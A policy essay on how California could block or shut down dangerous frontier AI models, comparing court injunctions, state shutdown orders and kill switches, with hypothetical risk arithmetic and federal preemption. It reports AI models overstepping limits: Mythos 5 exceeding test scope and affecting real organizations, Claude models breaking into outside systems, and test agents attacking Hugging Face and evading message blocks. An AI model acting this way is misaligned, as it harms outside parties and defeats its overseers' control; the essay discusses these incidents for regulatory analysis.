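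These standards apply to whatever the law requires the state to prove, and the law need not require proof that a disaster will happen. A judge can be certain that a revolver has one bullet in its six chambers without believing that the next pull of the trigger will probably fire it. If a law let courts block models that pose a material risk, the attorney general would have to show that such a risk probably exists, but the risk itself could be quite small.

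California judges already make predictions like this when they issue gun violence restraining orders, which keep guns away from people who seem dangerous, whether or not they have broken a law. A judge can issue a temporary order if there is a substantial likelihood that the person poses a significant danger in the near future. For an order of a year or more, whoever requests it must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence. Legislators could do the same for AI models, setting a lower standard for a two-week pause than for a long ban. Evaluators' current tests might rarely produce clear and convincing evidence about a new model.

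### A hypothetical case: a 3% chance of $20 billion in damage

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that is very good at hacking. An evaluator estimates a 3% chance that within six months the model will, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack that does $20 billion in property damage. The attorney general asks a judge to delay the release by a month, which would cost the company $200 million. These figures are invented.

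The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

If a hundred companies released models like this one, about three of the releases would end in disaster, and the average damage per release would be $600 million. The result in court would depend heavily on the test:

| Test | What the judge would decide | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of harms | Whether $600 million in expected damage outweighs a $200 million loss | The state wins, if a month is long enough to fix the problem |
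| "More likely than not" that the disaster will happen | Whether the chance is above 50% | The company wins easily |
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Whether a risk of this kind probably exists | The state probably wins |

The balance of harms favors the state by three to one, but only if the month's delay removes the danger. If the company released the same model unchanged after the month, the attack might come a month later. Even if the delay eliminated one of six months of evenly spread risk, it would prevent only about $100 million in expected damage, at a cost of $200 million. If the company used the month to repair its safeguards and cut the risk by two-thirds, the delay would prevent $400 million. The attorney general would therefore have to tell the judge what the company could fix in that time, and the repair would need to remove at least a third of the risk to justify the delay.

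The answer also depends on the estimated chance of damage. At 1%, the expected damage is $200 million and the two sides are equal. If the company's expert persuaded the judge that the chance was 0.5%, the balance would favor the company, and two honest experts could easily disagree by that much.

Judges rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and some would distrust it. They would also consider who bears each loss. The victims of a $20 billion cyberattack could probably never recover all their losses from the developer. But the state does not have to post a bond, so a company that won at trial would usually be unable to recover its $200 million.

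If the state had to prove that the disaster itself was more likely than not, the size of the damage would make no difference. The state would lose if the chance of an attack were 3%, even if the attack would do $20 trillion in damage. Few legislators would choose that rule, but they could adopt it by accident if they wrote that a court may block a model that "will cause" or "is likely to cause" a catastrophe. A federal judge might also apply it by reading *Winter* as requiring the harm itself to be likely.

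The state would have a stronger case under SB 53's phrase, "foreseeable and material risk". The evaluator has already foreseen the damage, which is twenty times the law's $1 billion figure, so the lawyers would mostly argue about whether the risk is "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on its probability and its importance to the company. A judge who treated AI risks the same way would probably consider a 3% chance of losing $20 billion material.

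### Evidence for the estimate

The 3% would be the hardest figure to defend because developers and evaluators mostly describe risks in words. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls one kind of danger "very unlikely" and another "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also uses "somewhat unlikely", which one reader could take to mean 20% and another 40%. The attorney general would have to build a case from several kinds of evidence, none of which gives a probability directly.

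Capability tests show what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. Results like these help the state more than the company, because no test can rule out that a model could do something worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

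Lawyers would also ask how the evaluators did their work. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model for its capability tests. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version. An attorney general would want to see the first draft, although nothing suggests that the edits changed the findings.

Safeguard tests are useful only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where people rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The filters could have performed perfectly in a laboratory test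 during those months. The state would therefore need test results and records of where a company's safeguards are running.

Incident records often persuade a judge more than tests do, because they concern something that has already happened. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers tests of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. The attorney general could cite that rate, about one run in five. Anthropic could answer that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were switched off.

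The parties would also argue about what an incident means. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. According to a list of criticisms of the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals in the model, and later walked the letter back. Qualified experts could offer a judge both explanations. If a misconfiguration was the cause, the company could fix its test environment and keep using the model, but if the model was the cause, the judge would have a much better reason to block it.

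A company can also miss evidence when it searches its records in good faith. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. The company found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the scan had missed, while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An attorney general might have a week to do the same job with far fewer people, and would depend on the company to run the search.

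The developer's own risk report would be valuable to the state because courts generally let a party's statements be used against it. Anthropic's August report lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and might recognize tests more often than it thinks. The attorney general could quote these passages to a judge. If that happened often, companies' lawyers would start removing such passages, and the reports would become less useful to everyone. Legislators could reduce this incentive by barring courts from treating a candid statement of uncertainty as an admission that a model is dangerous.

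### METR's review as evidence

METR's review of the August report is a realistic example of what a judge might receive. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals the company did not intend) was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

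On this evidence, Anthropic would probably have won if the attorney general had tried to block one of those models. The state must show that a model is probably dangerous enough to meet the legal test, and Anthropic's lawyers would have led with the independent reviewers' best guess, which was that the risk was low. The attorney general would have quoted the words "far from adequate", but they mean that Anthropic had not proved its models safe, which falls well short of proving them dangerous.

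With the same review and the same witnesses, the company would probably have lost if the law had required it to prove that its model was safe. Drug companies carry that burden of proof when they apply to sell a new medicine. None of the reported parts of Anthropic's letter would put it on AI developers.

The state's one argument would be that a "low" risk can still be material. A 1% chance of a catastrophe is low by most people's standards, but it could be a material risk if the catastrophe would kill thousands of people. The attorney general would have to ask METR's reviewers roughly what probability they meant by "low," and they might not be willing to give a number.

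The reviewers' main reason for reassurance would also weaken with time, because if a model is safe mostly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that is little evidence that a stronger successor would be safe. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. No such record exists before a release, when a court order would do the most good.

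A judge would want to know how thorough METR's October review was. METR called it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments but kept its conclusions. A judge would probably give more weight to a witness who had tested the model directly.

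The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The state would have to obtain the examples, but they might be the most useful part of the file for the attorney general, because a judge can understand a specific failure much more easily than a general opinion about risk.

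METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about other risks. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research in the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models' catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A judge might hear honest experts disagree about whether a company had crossed its own warning threshold.

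### Expert witnesses

A preliminary hearing often involves little live testimony. In a 1970 fraud case, the Supreme Court of California reviewed an injunction that a trial judge had decided based on the pleadings, sworn written statements and oral argument. An evaluator in an AI case would probably have to put their findings into a sworn statement, because courts generally treat a report written outside court as hearsay.

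The judge would then have to decide which expert opinions to consider. The leading California case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, sued the university over a failed clinical trial. The company had earned about $100,000 in its best year, but its expert put its lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion, arguing that its product was innovative enough to make it a market leader. The trial judge excluded this opinion as speculation, and the California Supreme Court agreed.

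Under *Sargon*, a judge should exclude an expert's opinion if it relies on material that an expert in the field could not reasonably use, if the material does not support the expert's reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge should not exclude an opinion merely because the other side's expert is more convincing.

Under this rule, a court might exclude the evaluator's 3% risk estimate in the hypothetical hacking case if it were based on instinct. The court would be much more likely to admit an estimate that started with the model's success rate in realistic attacks, then factored in how many criminal groups could use the model and how much damage similar attacks had done, even though every step would be uncertain. The rule also applies to the company's experts, so one who testified that the risk was "negligible" would have to explain why.

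California has a separate rule for new scientific techniques. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), whoever relies on one must show that the relevant scientists generally accept it. A developer could argue that AI evaluation is too young to qualify, and could quote the academics who told Newsom in 2025 that the field still lacked a rigorous science. The attorney general might avoid the dispute with a demonstration. If the model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network while a neutral expert watches, the court can understand the result without a new scientific theory. The objection would be much stronger against a claim that the model is hiding its abilities during tests.

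### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Much of the best evidence would be secret. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential material might help rival developers move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A judge who saw only the conclusions therefore could not check how METR had chosen among them.

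Redactions can also affect a close case. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If a law had set a limit at two, the public version would have made Anthropic look safely below it.

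In California, a company may refuse to disclose a trade secret unless the refusal would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Judges usually issue a protective order that lets the other side's lawyers and outside experts see the material but forbids them to use it for anything else. This would be awkward in AI cases, because many experts who could understand the material work for the company's competitors or may want to later.

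To keep the material from the public, the judge would also have to seal it. California court records are open unless a judge finds an overriding interest in sealing them, and the judge must seal no more than necessary. Protecting a trade secret can justify sealing, and instructions for making a virus or details of an unpatched software flaw would be an even stronger reason. The judge could view the dangerous output on a computer with no internet connection, hear that part of the testimony in private and publish a decision that leaves out the details. The public would then have to trust much of the decision without seeing the evidence for it, particularly if the judge allowed the model's release.

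### Whether judges could decide in time

The waste case gives little reason to expect a quick resolution. Imperial County filed its claim in February 1981. The trial judge held hearings on nine days between May and July and issued the injunction in August. When the Supreme Court upheld it in November 1983, the case had still not gone to trial. The 1970 fraud case was worse, since the same preliminary order came before appellate courts four times.

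In an AI case, unlike most disputes about danger, experts can repeat the tests. A neutral expert can give the same model the same task a hundred times and count the results, whereas nobody can rerun an oil spill to see what caused it. A judge could pause the model with a restraining order, call for new tests and have the results by the next hearing, which is normally 15 days later. A review as long as METR's 10 business days with Opus 5.5 would just fit in that time.

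The judge could appoint the court's own expert to run those tests. California's Evidence Code allows this in any case where expert evidence is needed, and in a civil case the judge can divide the cost between the parties. Both sides can question the appointed expert and still call their own witnesses. It would be hard to find someone within a few days who understands frontier models and has no ties to the developer, its rivals or the evaluator who reported the danger. A bill could create a standing panel of experts, with contracts, background checks and secure computers arranged in advance.

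An appointed expert could also become too powerful. A judge who does not follow the technical argument may adopt the expert's answer, so that someone nobody elected or confirmed in effect decides whether to block the model. Legislators could limit this by sending all such cases to a few judges, who would learn the basics and get better at spotting weak reasoning. Legislators could also require the rival experts to meet before the hearing and file a joint list of what they agree on. In the hacking case, the experts might accept the test results and disagree only about how many criminals could use the model, a question a judge could sensibly decide in an afternoon.

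In some cases the judge would still be unable to tell who was right. The state would lose those cases under the ordinary burden of proof, and the company could release the model. An easier standard for two-week pauses would matter most in these cases, because the judge could delay the release while someone reran the tests.

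## Court orders compared with kill switches and state shutdown orders

Under Anthropic's proposal, a company could keep using a dangerous model until a judge told it to stop. California's leaders have so far shown more interest in two other designs. One would require developers to build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. The other would let state officials order an emergency shutdown themselves, and a company that disagreed would have to go to court afterwards.

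| | Court order | State shutdown order | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, if the attorney general applies | A state official | The developer |
| How fast | Usually a day or more after the state gives notice | Hours | Minutes, once the developer decides |
| Proof needed beforehand | Enough to persuade a judge | Enough to satisfy the official | None |
| Who must go to court | The state, before the model stops | The company, after the model stops | Nobody, unless the developer fails to build the switch |

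A law could include all three, because a shutdown order achieves little if the company can't carry it out quickly, and a company with a kill switch may still refuse to use it. Newsom's advisers, OpenAI and Anthropic all accept that developers should be able to shut their models down, but they differ over what should happen when a company refuses to do so.

### What a kill switch can and can't do

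SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further on kill switches than his September order did. Under the version the California Legislature passed, before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe in its safety protocol when it would do so. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's machines, which would have put a second switch outside the developer's control.

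Shutting down a model that customers use over the internet is mostly ordinary engineering. The developer stops accepting requests, ends running sessions, shuts down the copies on its own chips and its cloud partners' chips, and revokes the passwords and keys that the model's agents use to reach other systems. But a program that an agent started on someone else's computer may keep running after the agent stops. A test in the developer's own data center could easily miss such a program, which is a good reason to have an outsider check the kill switch regularly, as Newsom's order suggested.

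Anthropic told Newsom that requiring full-model kill switches could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". Rozen and Stanciuc report little of Anthropic's reasoning, but the attack on Hugging Face shows why it might be right. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers and could presumably have stopped them at any time, but it didn't know it needed to until more than a week after the attack ended. A law requiring a kill switch would not have helped OpenAI find out sooner.

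A full shutdown is also so disruptive that executives will hesitate to order one. If one of a model's 100 million users is planning a crime, no company will cut off all the others. Anthropic therefore prefers narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. A company can take these steps on suspicion, because a mistake does the company little harm.

A narrow step, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer, helps only if the company knows which agent or customer is the problem and the step works. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had blocked its agents' messages, but they soon found another way to communicate. Disabling one of the roughly 700 attackers would have made almost no difference, and there was no customer to cut off because OpenAI was running the test itself.

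Narrow steps therefore work best against misuse by customers. They are much weaker when a developer loses control of many agents at once, the kind of incident that alarmed Newsom. Anthropic's position allows for this, since the company accepts full shutdown controls and objected only to a law limited to them.

OpenAI's recommendations of 20 October came closer to such a law. According to Stanciuc, who relies on Politico, OpenAI backed shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block risky models. With those two measures alone, an auditor could find a danger and the company could end it, but nobody outside the company could make it act. OpenAI may have been thinking of its own legal situation, because California's attorney general had served it with a subpoena about three weeks earlier. Leaving court orders out of its letter does not show that OpenAI opposed them, though,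 and Stanciuc reports no argument by OpenAI against them.

### The state's November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency answered Newsom's questions on 18 November in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommended a kill switch and a power for the state to order its use. Companies would have to develop "risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and these protocols would have to be verified. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California.

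The Lost Coast Outpost describes the trigger for such an order in two ways. In one passage, officials could shut down AI systems "they deem dangerous", and in another, they could do so when companies refuse to contain systems that "go awry".

These could lead to very different results. If the company must have refused to act before the state can issue an order, officials must first ask it to act. Most companies would probably agree, so the state would seldom need to issue an order. If the model must also have gone awry, officials might be unable to stop the hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a virus, because that model is dangerous when it does what its users ask and hasn't escaped anyone's control. The court order Anthropic proposes would cover it, as would a power to shut down any system that officials consider dangerous.

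The governor's summary of the recommendations mentions no role for a judge before or after a shutdown. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had criticized Anthropic's federal draft, praised the full report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authority, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, urged Newsom and the Legislature to enact the recommendations right away.

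Anthropic's response was polite but less specific. The company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as the independent evaluation of models, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. The report is also closest to Anthropic's own letter on evaluation.

*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the AI risk management website Bureau of AI, is more skeptical. It argues that legislators can authorize an emergency shutdown in a sentence, but this doesn't settle what evidence should trigger it, who may act, or whether anyone has tested the procedure. It makes the same criticism of proposals in Congress, which also assume that somebody will recognize an imminent catastrophe.

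The November recommendations at least partly address testing, since they would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. A vague trigger would be a more serious problem. An official who isn't sure whether the law covers a case may wait too long for fear of being sued, while another may act on a rumor because the law doesn't require stronger evidence.

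### How much time a judge would cost

Officials can act faster than courts, but the difference may be small. In the hypothetical virus case, a warning arrives on Monday and experts need two days to check it, whoever issues the order. An official with shutdown authority could then sign an order on Wednesday evening, while a judge could issue one on Friday. Going to a judge therefore adds about two days, or less if the judge agrees to act without the usual notice.

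Those two days don't matter if the company plans to release the model in September and nobody is using it yet, but they could matter a great deal during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Take the hypothetical hacking model again, and suppose it is already on sale. Its expected damage of $600 million over six months comes to about $3.3 million a day. Withdrawing it costs the company $200 million a month, or about $6.7 million a day. Assume that a judge will rule after two days in any case and will get the answer right:

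- If the official is right about the danger, leaving the model on sale for those two days costs the public about $6.7 million in expected damage.
- If the official is wrong and the model is safe, withdrawing it for those two days costs the company about $13.3 million.

The official should act before the judge rules only if he is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose that agents running the same model have escaped and have a 1% chance each day of doing $20 billion in damage. Waiting two days costs the public about $400 million in expected damage. The official could be wrong in 29 cases out of 30 and still do more good than harm by acting first.

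The case for acting without a judge is strong when something is already going wrong but fairly weak when a model is only risky. The narrower of the two descriptions of the November recommendations roughly fits this distinction, because it concerns a system that has gone awry and a company that refuses to contain it. Anthropic's design makes more sense for disputes over a release or months of internal use, where a judge has time to hear both sides.

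### Who has to go to court

To get a court order, the state has to start a case and persuade a judge while the model keeps running, so delay helps the company. Delay helps the state under a state shutdown order, because the model stays off while the company starts a case and tries to persuade a judge.

If the experts disagree and the judge can't tell who is right, an attorney general asking for an injunction loses. But when California judges review an agency's decision, they often ask only whether substantial evidence supports it, even if they might have decided differently. An official who ordered a shutdown based on one competent evaluator's findings could therefore win even if another competent evaluator disagreed. In a close case, the choice between court orders and state shutdown orders could matter more than the wording of the legal test.

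American safety law uses both court orders and shutdown orders issued by inspectors. Under the federal workplace safety law, which Anthropic's head of federal affairs used as a comparison, the government has to ask a federal court to stop the work if an employer won't remove an imminent danger. But a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order later. California's own workplace inspectors can immediately forbid the use of a dangerous machine, and the employer is entitled to a hearing within 24 hours of asking for one.

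The US Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*. Over mining companies' objections, it upheld a law that let federal officials halt surface mining before any hearing, because the officials were responding to serious dangers and the companies could get a prompt review. For example, the companies could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

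The right to a hearing would therefore not stop a California AI law from letting officials act first, if the law gave companies a quick way to object. But AI shutdowns would be harder to review than mine closures. If a mine inspector finds a cracked roof, another inspector can check it the next day. A judge reviewing the shutdown of a frontier model would need the kinds of tests and experts that an ordinary injunction case requires, and getting them might take two weeks. The company would lose money in the meantime, even if it turned out to be right.

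The choice also affects which politicians hold the power. Voters elect the attorney general, while the governor appoints and can dismiss the director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Having that office issue shutdown orders might make it easier to coordinate an emergency response with the police and hospitals, but it would also give the governor more control over the decision.

### Two federal actions against Anthropic

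The Trump administration's June order restricting foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Rozen describes as "cyber-capable", took effect without a judge's prior approval. The Commerce Department later lifted the order, and Rozen mentions no court ruling in between.

The episode shows how quickly officials can act. If the models were a threat in foreign hands, a week of legal argument could have given a hostile government time to copy their work or use them in an attack. It also shows the weakness of the design, because foreign customers lost access before anyone outside the government had examined its reasons.

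The order was also fairly narrow. It cut off every customer abroad but did not shut the models down, which resembled Anthropic's preferred step of cutting off a single customer. Narrow measures can still do a lot of damage if officials impose them without good evidence, so Anthropic's case for targeted steps doesn't remove the need for a judge.

The other episode began with a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defense work. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat. The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing its position in contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

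The ruling on the Pentagon's designation is the best evidence that officials may use the language of safety to punish a company that has annoyed them, which is the danger that requiring a court order first would guard against. But it also shows that review after the fact can work, since the judge examined the government's reasons, even though they concerned national security, and rejected them. The comparison is limited because a designation is not a shutdown order, and a federal department may behave quite differently from a California agency.

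Anthropic is rich enough to fight the federal government in court. A start-up might not last until the ruling, particularly if the state had switched off its only model. A hearing before the shutdown would protect such a company much better than a right to sue afterward.

California could limit the damage from a mistaken order by letting an official order a shutdown for only 48 hours, unless a judge extended it. The state would still have to prove its case in court, but it could stop the model first. At $6.7 million a day, a mistaken order would cost the hypothetical hacking company about $13 million, far less than an order that stayed in force until the company won a lawsuit. The bill would also have to stop officials from repeatedly reissuing the same order.

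### Proposals in Congress

Members of both houses of Congress have considered letting federal officials act first. In July 2026, House members proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Rozen, would let US officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. The bill therefore concerns who may order a shutdown as well as whether a company is able to carry one out.

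Its reported trigger is broad. An official could argue that a model puts the economy at risk if it might crash a stock market or disable banks' payment systems. The official could argue the same if the model threatened to put millions of people out of work, but that would be a very different use of an emergency power. Anthropic's tests, which concern catastrophic harm, would give officials much less discretion.

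In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed giving the government the power to block the release of certain models it considers unsafe. Companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. This would have reversed the roles in Anthropic's proposal to Newsom, with the government deciding and the company suing. As reported, the power covered only releases, so it would not have applied to the prototype in the attack on Hugging Face.

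Congress left for its pre-election break shortly after the talks. The senators had not moved forward by late October, when Rozen wrote her report.

### Limits on AI that improves itself

The November recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, a power that Anthropic's letter, as reported, does not include. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to Newsroom America, Bullock described this part of the report as a ban, but the Governor of California calls it a power to cap, which could range from a loose limit to a complete stop.

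A court order is poorly suited to a danger that builds up over a series of models, because a judge would have to find that one of them was dangerous enough to stop. A cap would limit the activity itself, without anyone having to prove that the latest model was dangerous.

State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented a bill with such a cap on 7 December, the day the new Legislature was sworn in. Their Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that the largest companies may use for recursive self-improvement. It targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

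Companies would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing power between safety research and other development. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the deployment of frontier models and make companies do more research into the models' risks. This would greatly change the office's job, which is now mainly to receive documents from developers.

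A weakness of capping the share of computing power used for self-improvement is that a company can use more by buying more chips. Under a 20% cap, a company with a million chips may use 200,000 of them for self-improvement. If it buys another million, it may use 400,000. To hold the company at 200,000, the office would have to cut the cap to 10%. Quarterly adjustments would allow for that, provided the office noticed the new chips and was willing to act.

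Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement. If a model fixes a bug in its developer's training software, the work may be routine maintenance or a small step toward a stronger successor, and the developer would have a good reason to call it maintenance.

The main argument for a cap is that no company wants to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker and Bonta, said that fear of falling behind competitors keeps developers from carrying out basic safety practices. A limit on five rivals at once would ease that pressure among them, while a court order against one could make it worse, since the other four could use the pause to catch up.

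A cap and a court order could still work well together. If a company exceeded its cap, the attorney general could prove it with computing records, without asking experts to estimate the chance of a disaster. A judge could then order the company to comply, if the law allowed injunctions.

Under Anthropic's proposal, Bonta would be the one to go to court, but Becker's bill, which he supports, would give new powers to a different office. The other bills he backed that day concern further reporting duties under SB 53, developers' liability and the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training. In describing those bills, White does not mention a new procedure for asking a court to block a model.

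Lawmakers described further aims on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a legislative package that would set safety standards, strengthen human oversight, place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. The moratorium would go further than Becker's cap while it lasted. Requiring shutdown plans is closer to a kill switch than to a state shutdown order, because a company can have a plan and still refuse to use it.

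### Newsom and Becerra

Newsom has little time left to influence the choice. On 1 December he said he would issue another executive order the following week to support the new bills, so that state agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings* that Newsom would have liked the Legislature to pass them in a special session, where laws can take effect sooner. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, had urged him to call one or use his existing powers. Wolffe thought the decision would more likely fall to Becerra.

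Becerra has taken a much firmer position on AI safety since the campaign. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm policies on the issue, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra later called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. He also said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

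That last remark suggests he would not be satisfied with a kill switch that only the developer could decide to use, but it doesn't show whether he would want an official or a judge to give the order. Either would take the decision away from the company. As a former attorney general, he has experience asking courts for orders, but if he wants the state to be able to act within hours, he will probably prefer the power in Newsom's report.

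## Anthropic's federal bill and the federal limits on a state order

Whichever design Becerra and the Legislature choose, federal law could override it. Congress could bar states from blocking AI models, and a company could challenge a California order under the US Constitution. Anthropic had already circulated a bill in Congress that would displace part of California's law. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic's letter to Newsom is dated the day before.

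### The framework behind the bill

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the federal government but invited states to adapt it. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover the well-funded start-ups that SB 53 largely misses.

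Anthropic was less definite about blocking models. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the deployment of very dangerous ones, but it gave lawmakers a range of options and suggested that they could begin with a lighter one. In the most detailed option, a government agency would review the companies' documents and the evaluators' findings, and could act in any of four situations:

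- the company has not completed or published its risk report, its system cards or the independent evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could therefore act against a company that had shut out its evaluator, without proving that any model was dangerous. It could fine the company, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model customers were already using.

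Anthropic also suggested ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require it to sue for every remedy, or bar it from relying on its own view of the risk. If a catastrophe was imminent, temporary measures could take effect immediately and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. That is close to a 48-hour shutdown order that only a judge can extend, so in June Anthropic was at least open to officials acting before a judge ruled.

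Anthropic was firmer about state law, arguing that Congress should not preempt it without passing a federal regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, Congress should preempt only state rules on the specific functions it had chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company calls this kind of preemption "surgical".

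### The draft bill

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with three possible titles, an empty findings section and blanks for some of the penalties. Anthropic's name does not appear in it, but according to TechSpot, a company spokesperson told reporters that it represented the framework's proposals.

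The Commerce Department would enforce the law. After an evaluator's warning, it would have to take its evidence to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, where a judge could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. That is three times as long as a California restraining order normally lasts before a further hearing, but much shorter than a preliminary injunction that runs until trial.

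The grounds for an order are much narrower than in the framework. Commerce could reportedly block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large damage. A missing or obstructed evaluation would not be enough. In June Anthropic suggested that an agency might have to rely on evaluators' findings, but the draft would require Commerce to build its own case in addition to those findings.

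Two further provisions would make the Washington court the only place to seek a model's suspension. TechSpot reports that no other federal department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Hashim, the draft is written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The draft would also displace state rules on safety disclosures, incident reporting and evaluation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Rijo reports that states would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and business use of AI.

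### The conflict with the letter to Newsom

If Congress passed this draft unchanged, California could not use the power that Anthropic recommended to Newsom. Suppose the Legislature had already created that power when the evaluator found the hypothetical virus model in May. The attorney general would file on Thursday, and the company's lawyers would cite the federal statute. The judge would have to refuse the order because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The attorney general could then only ask the Commerce Department to go to court in Washington, and the department could decline.

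Anthropic does not appear to have explained the conflict directly. Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the draft about a week before the letter became public. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, he promised to revise the preemption language and said states should keep an important role in two areas, standards for evaluators and rules on a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He did not mention state court orders to block a model.

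Dario Amodei gave a different explanation on 7 December. He said that some congressional offices had asked for text reflecting the company's approach, and that his team had gone too far by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption language. He had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

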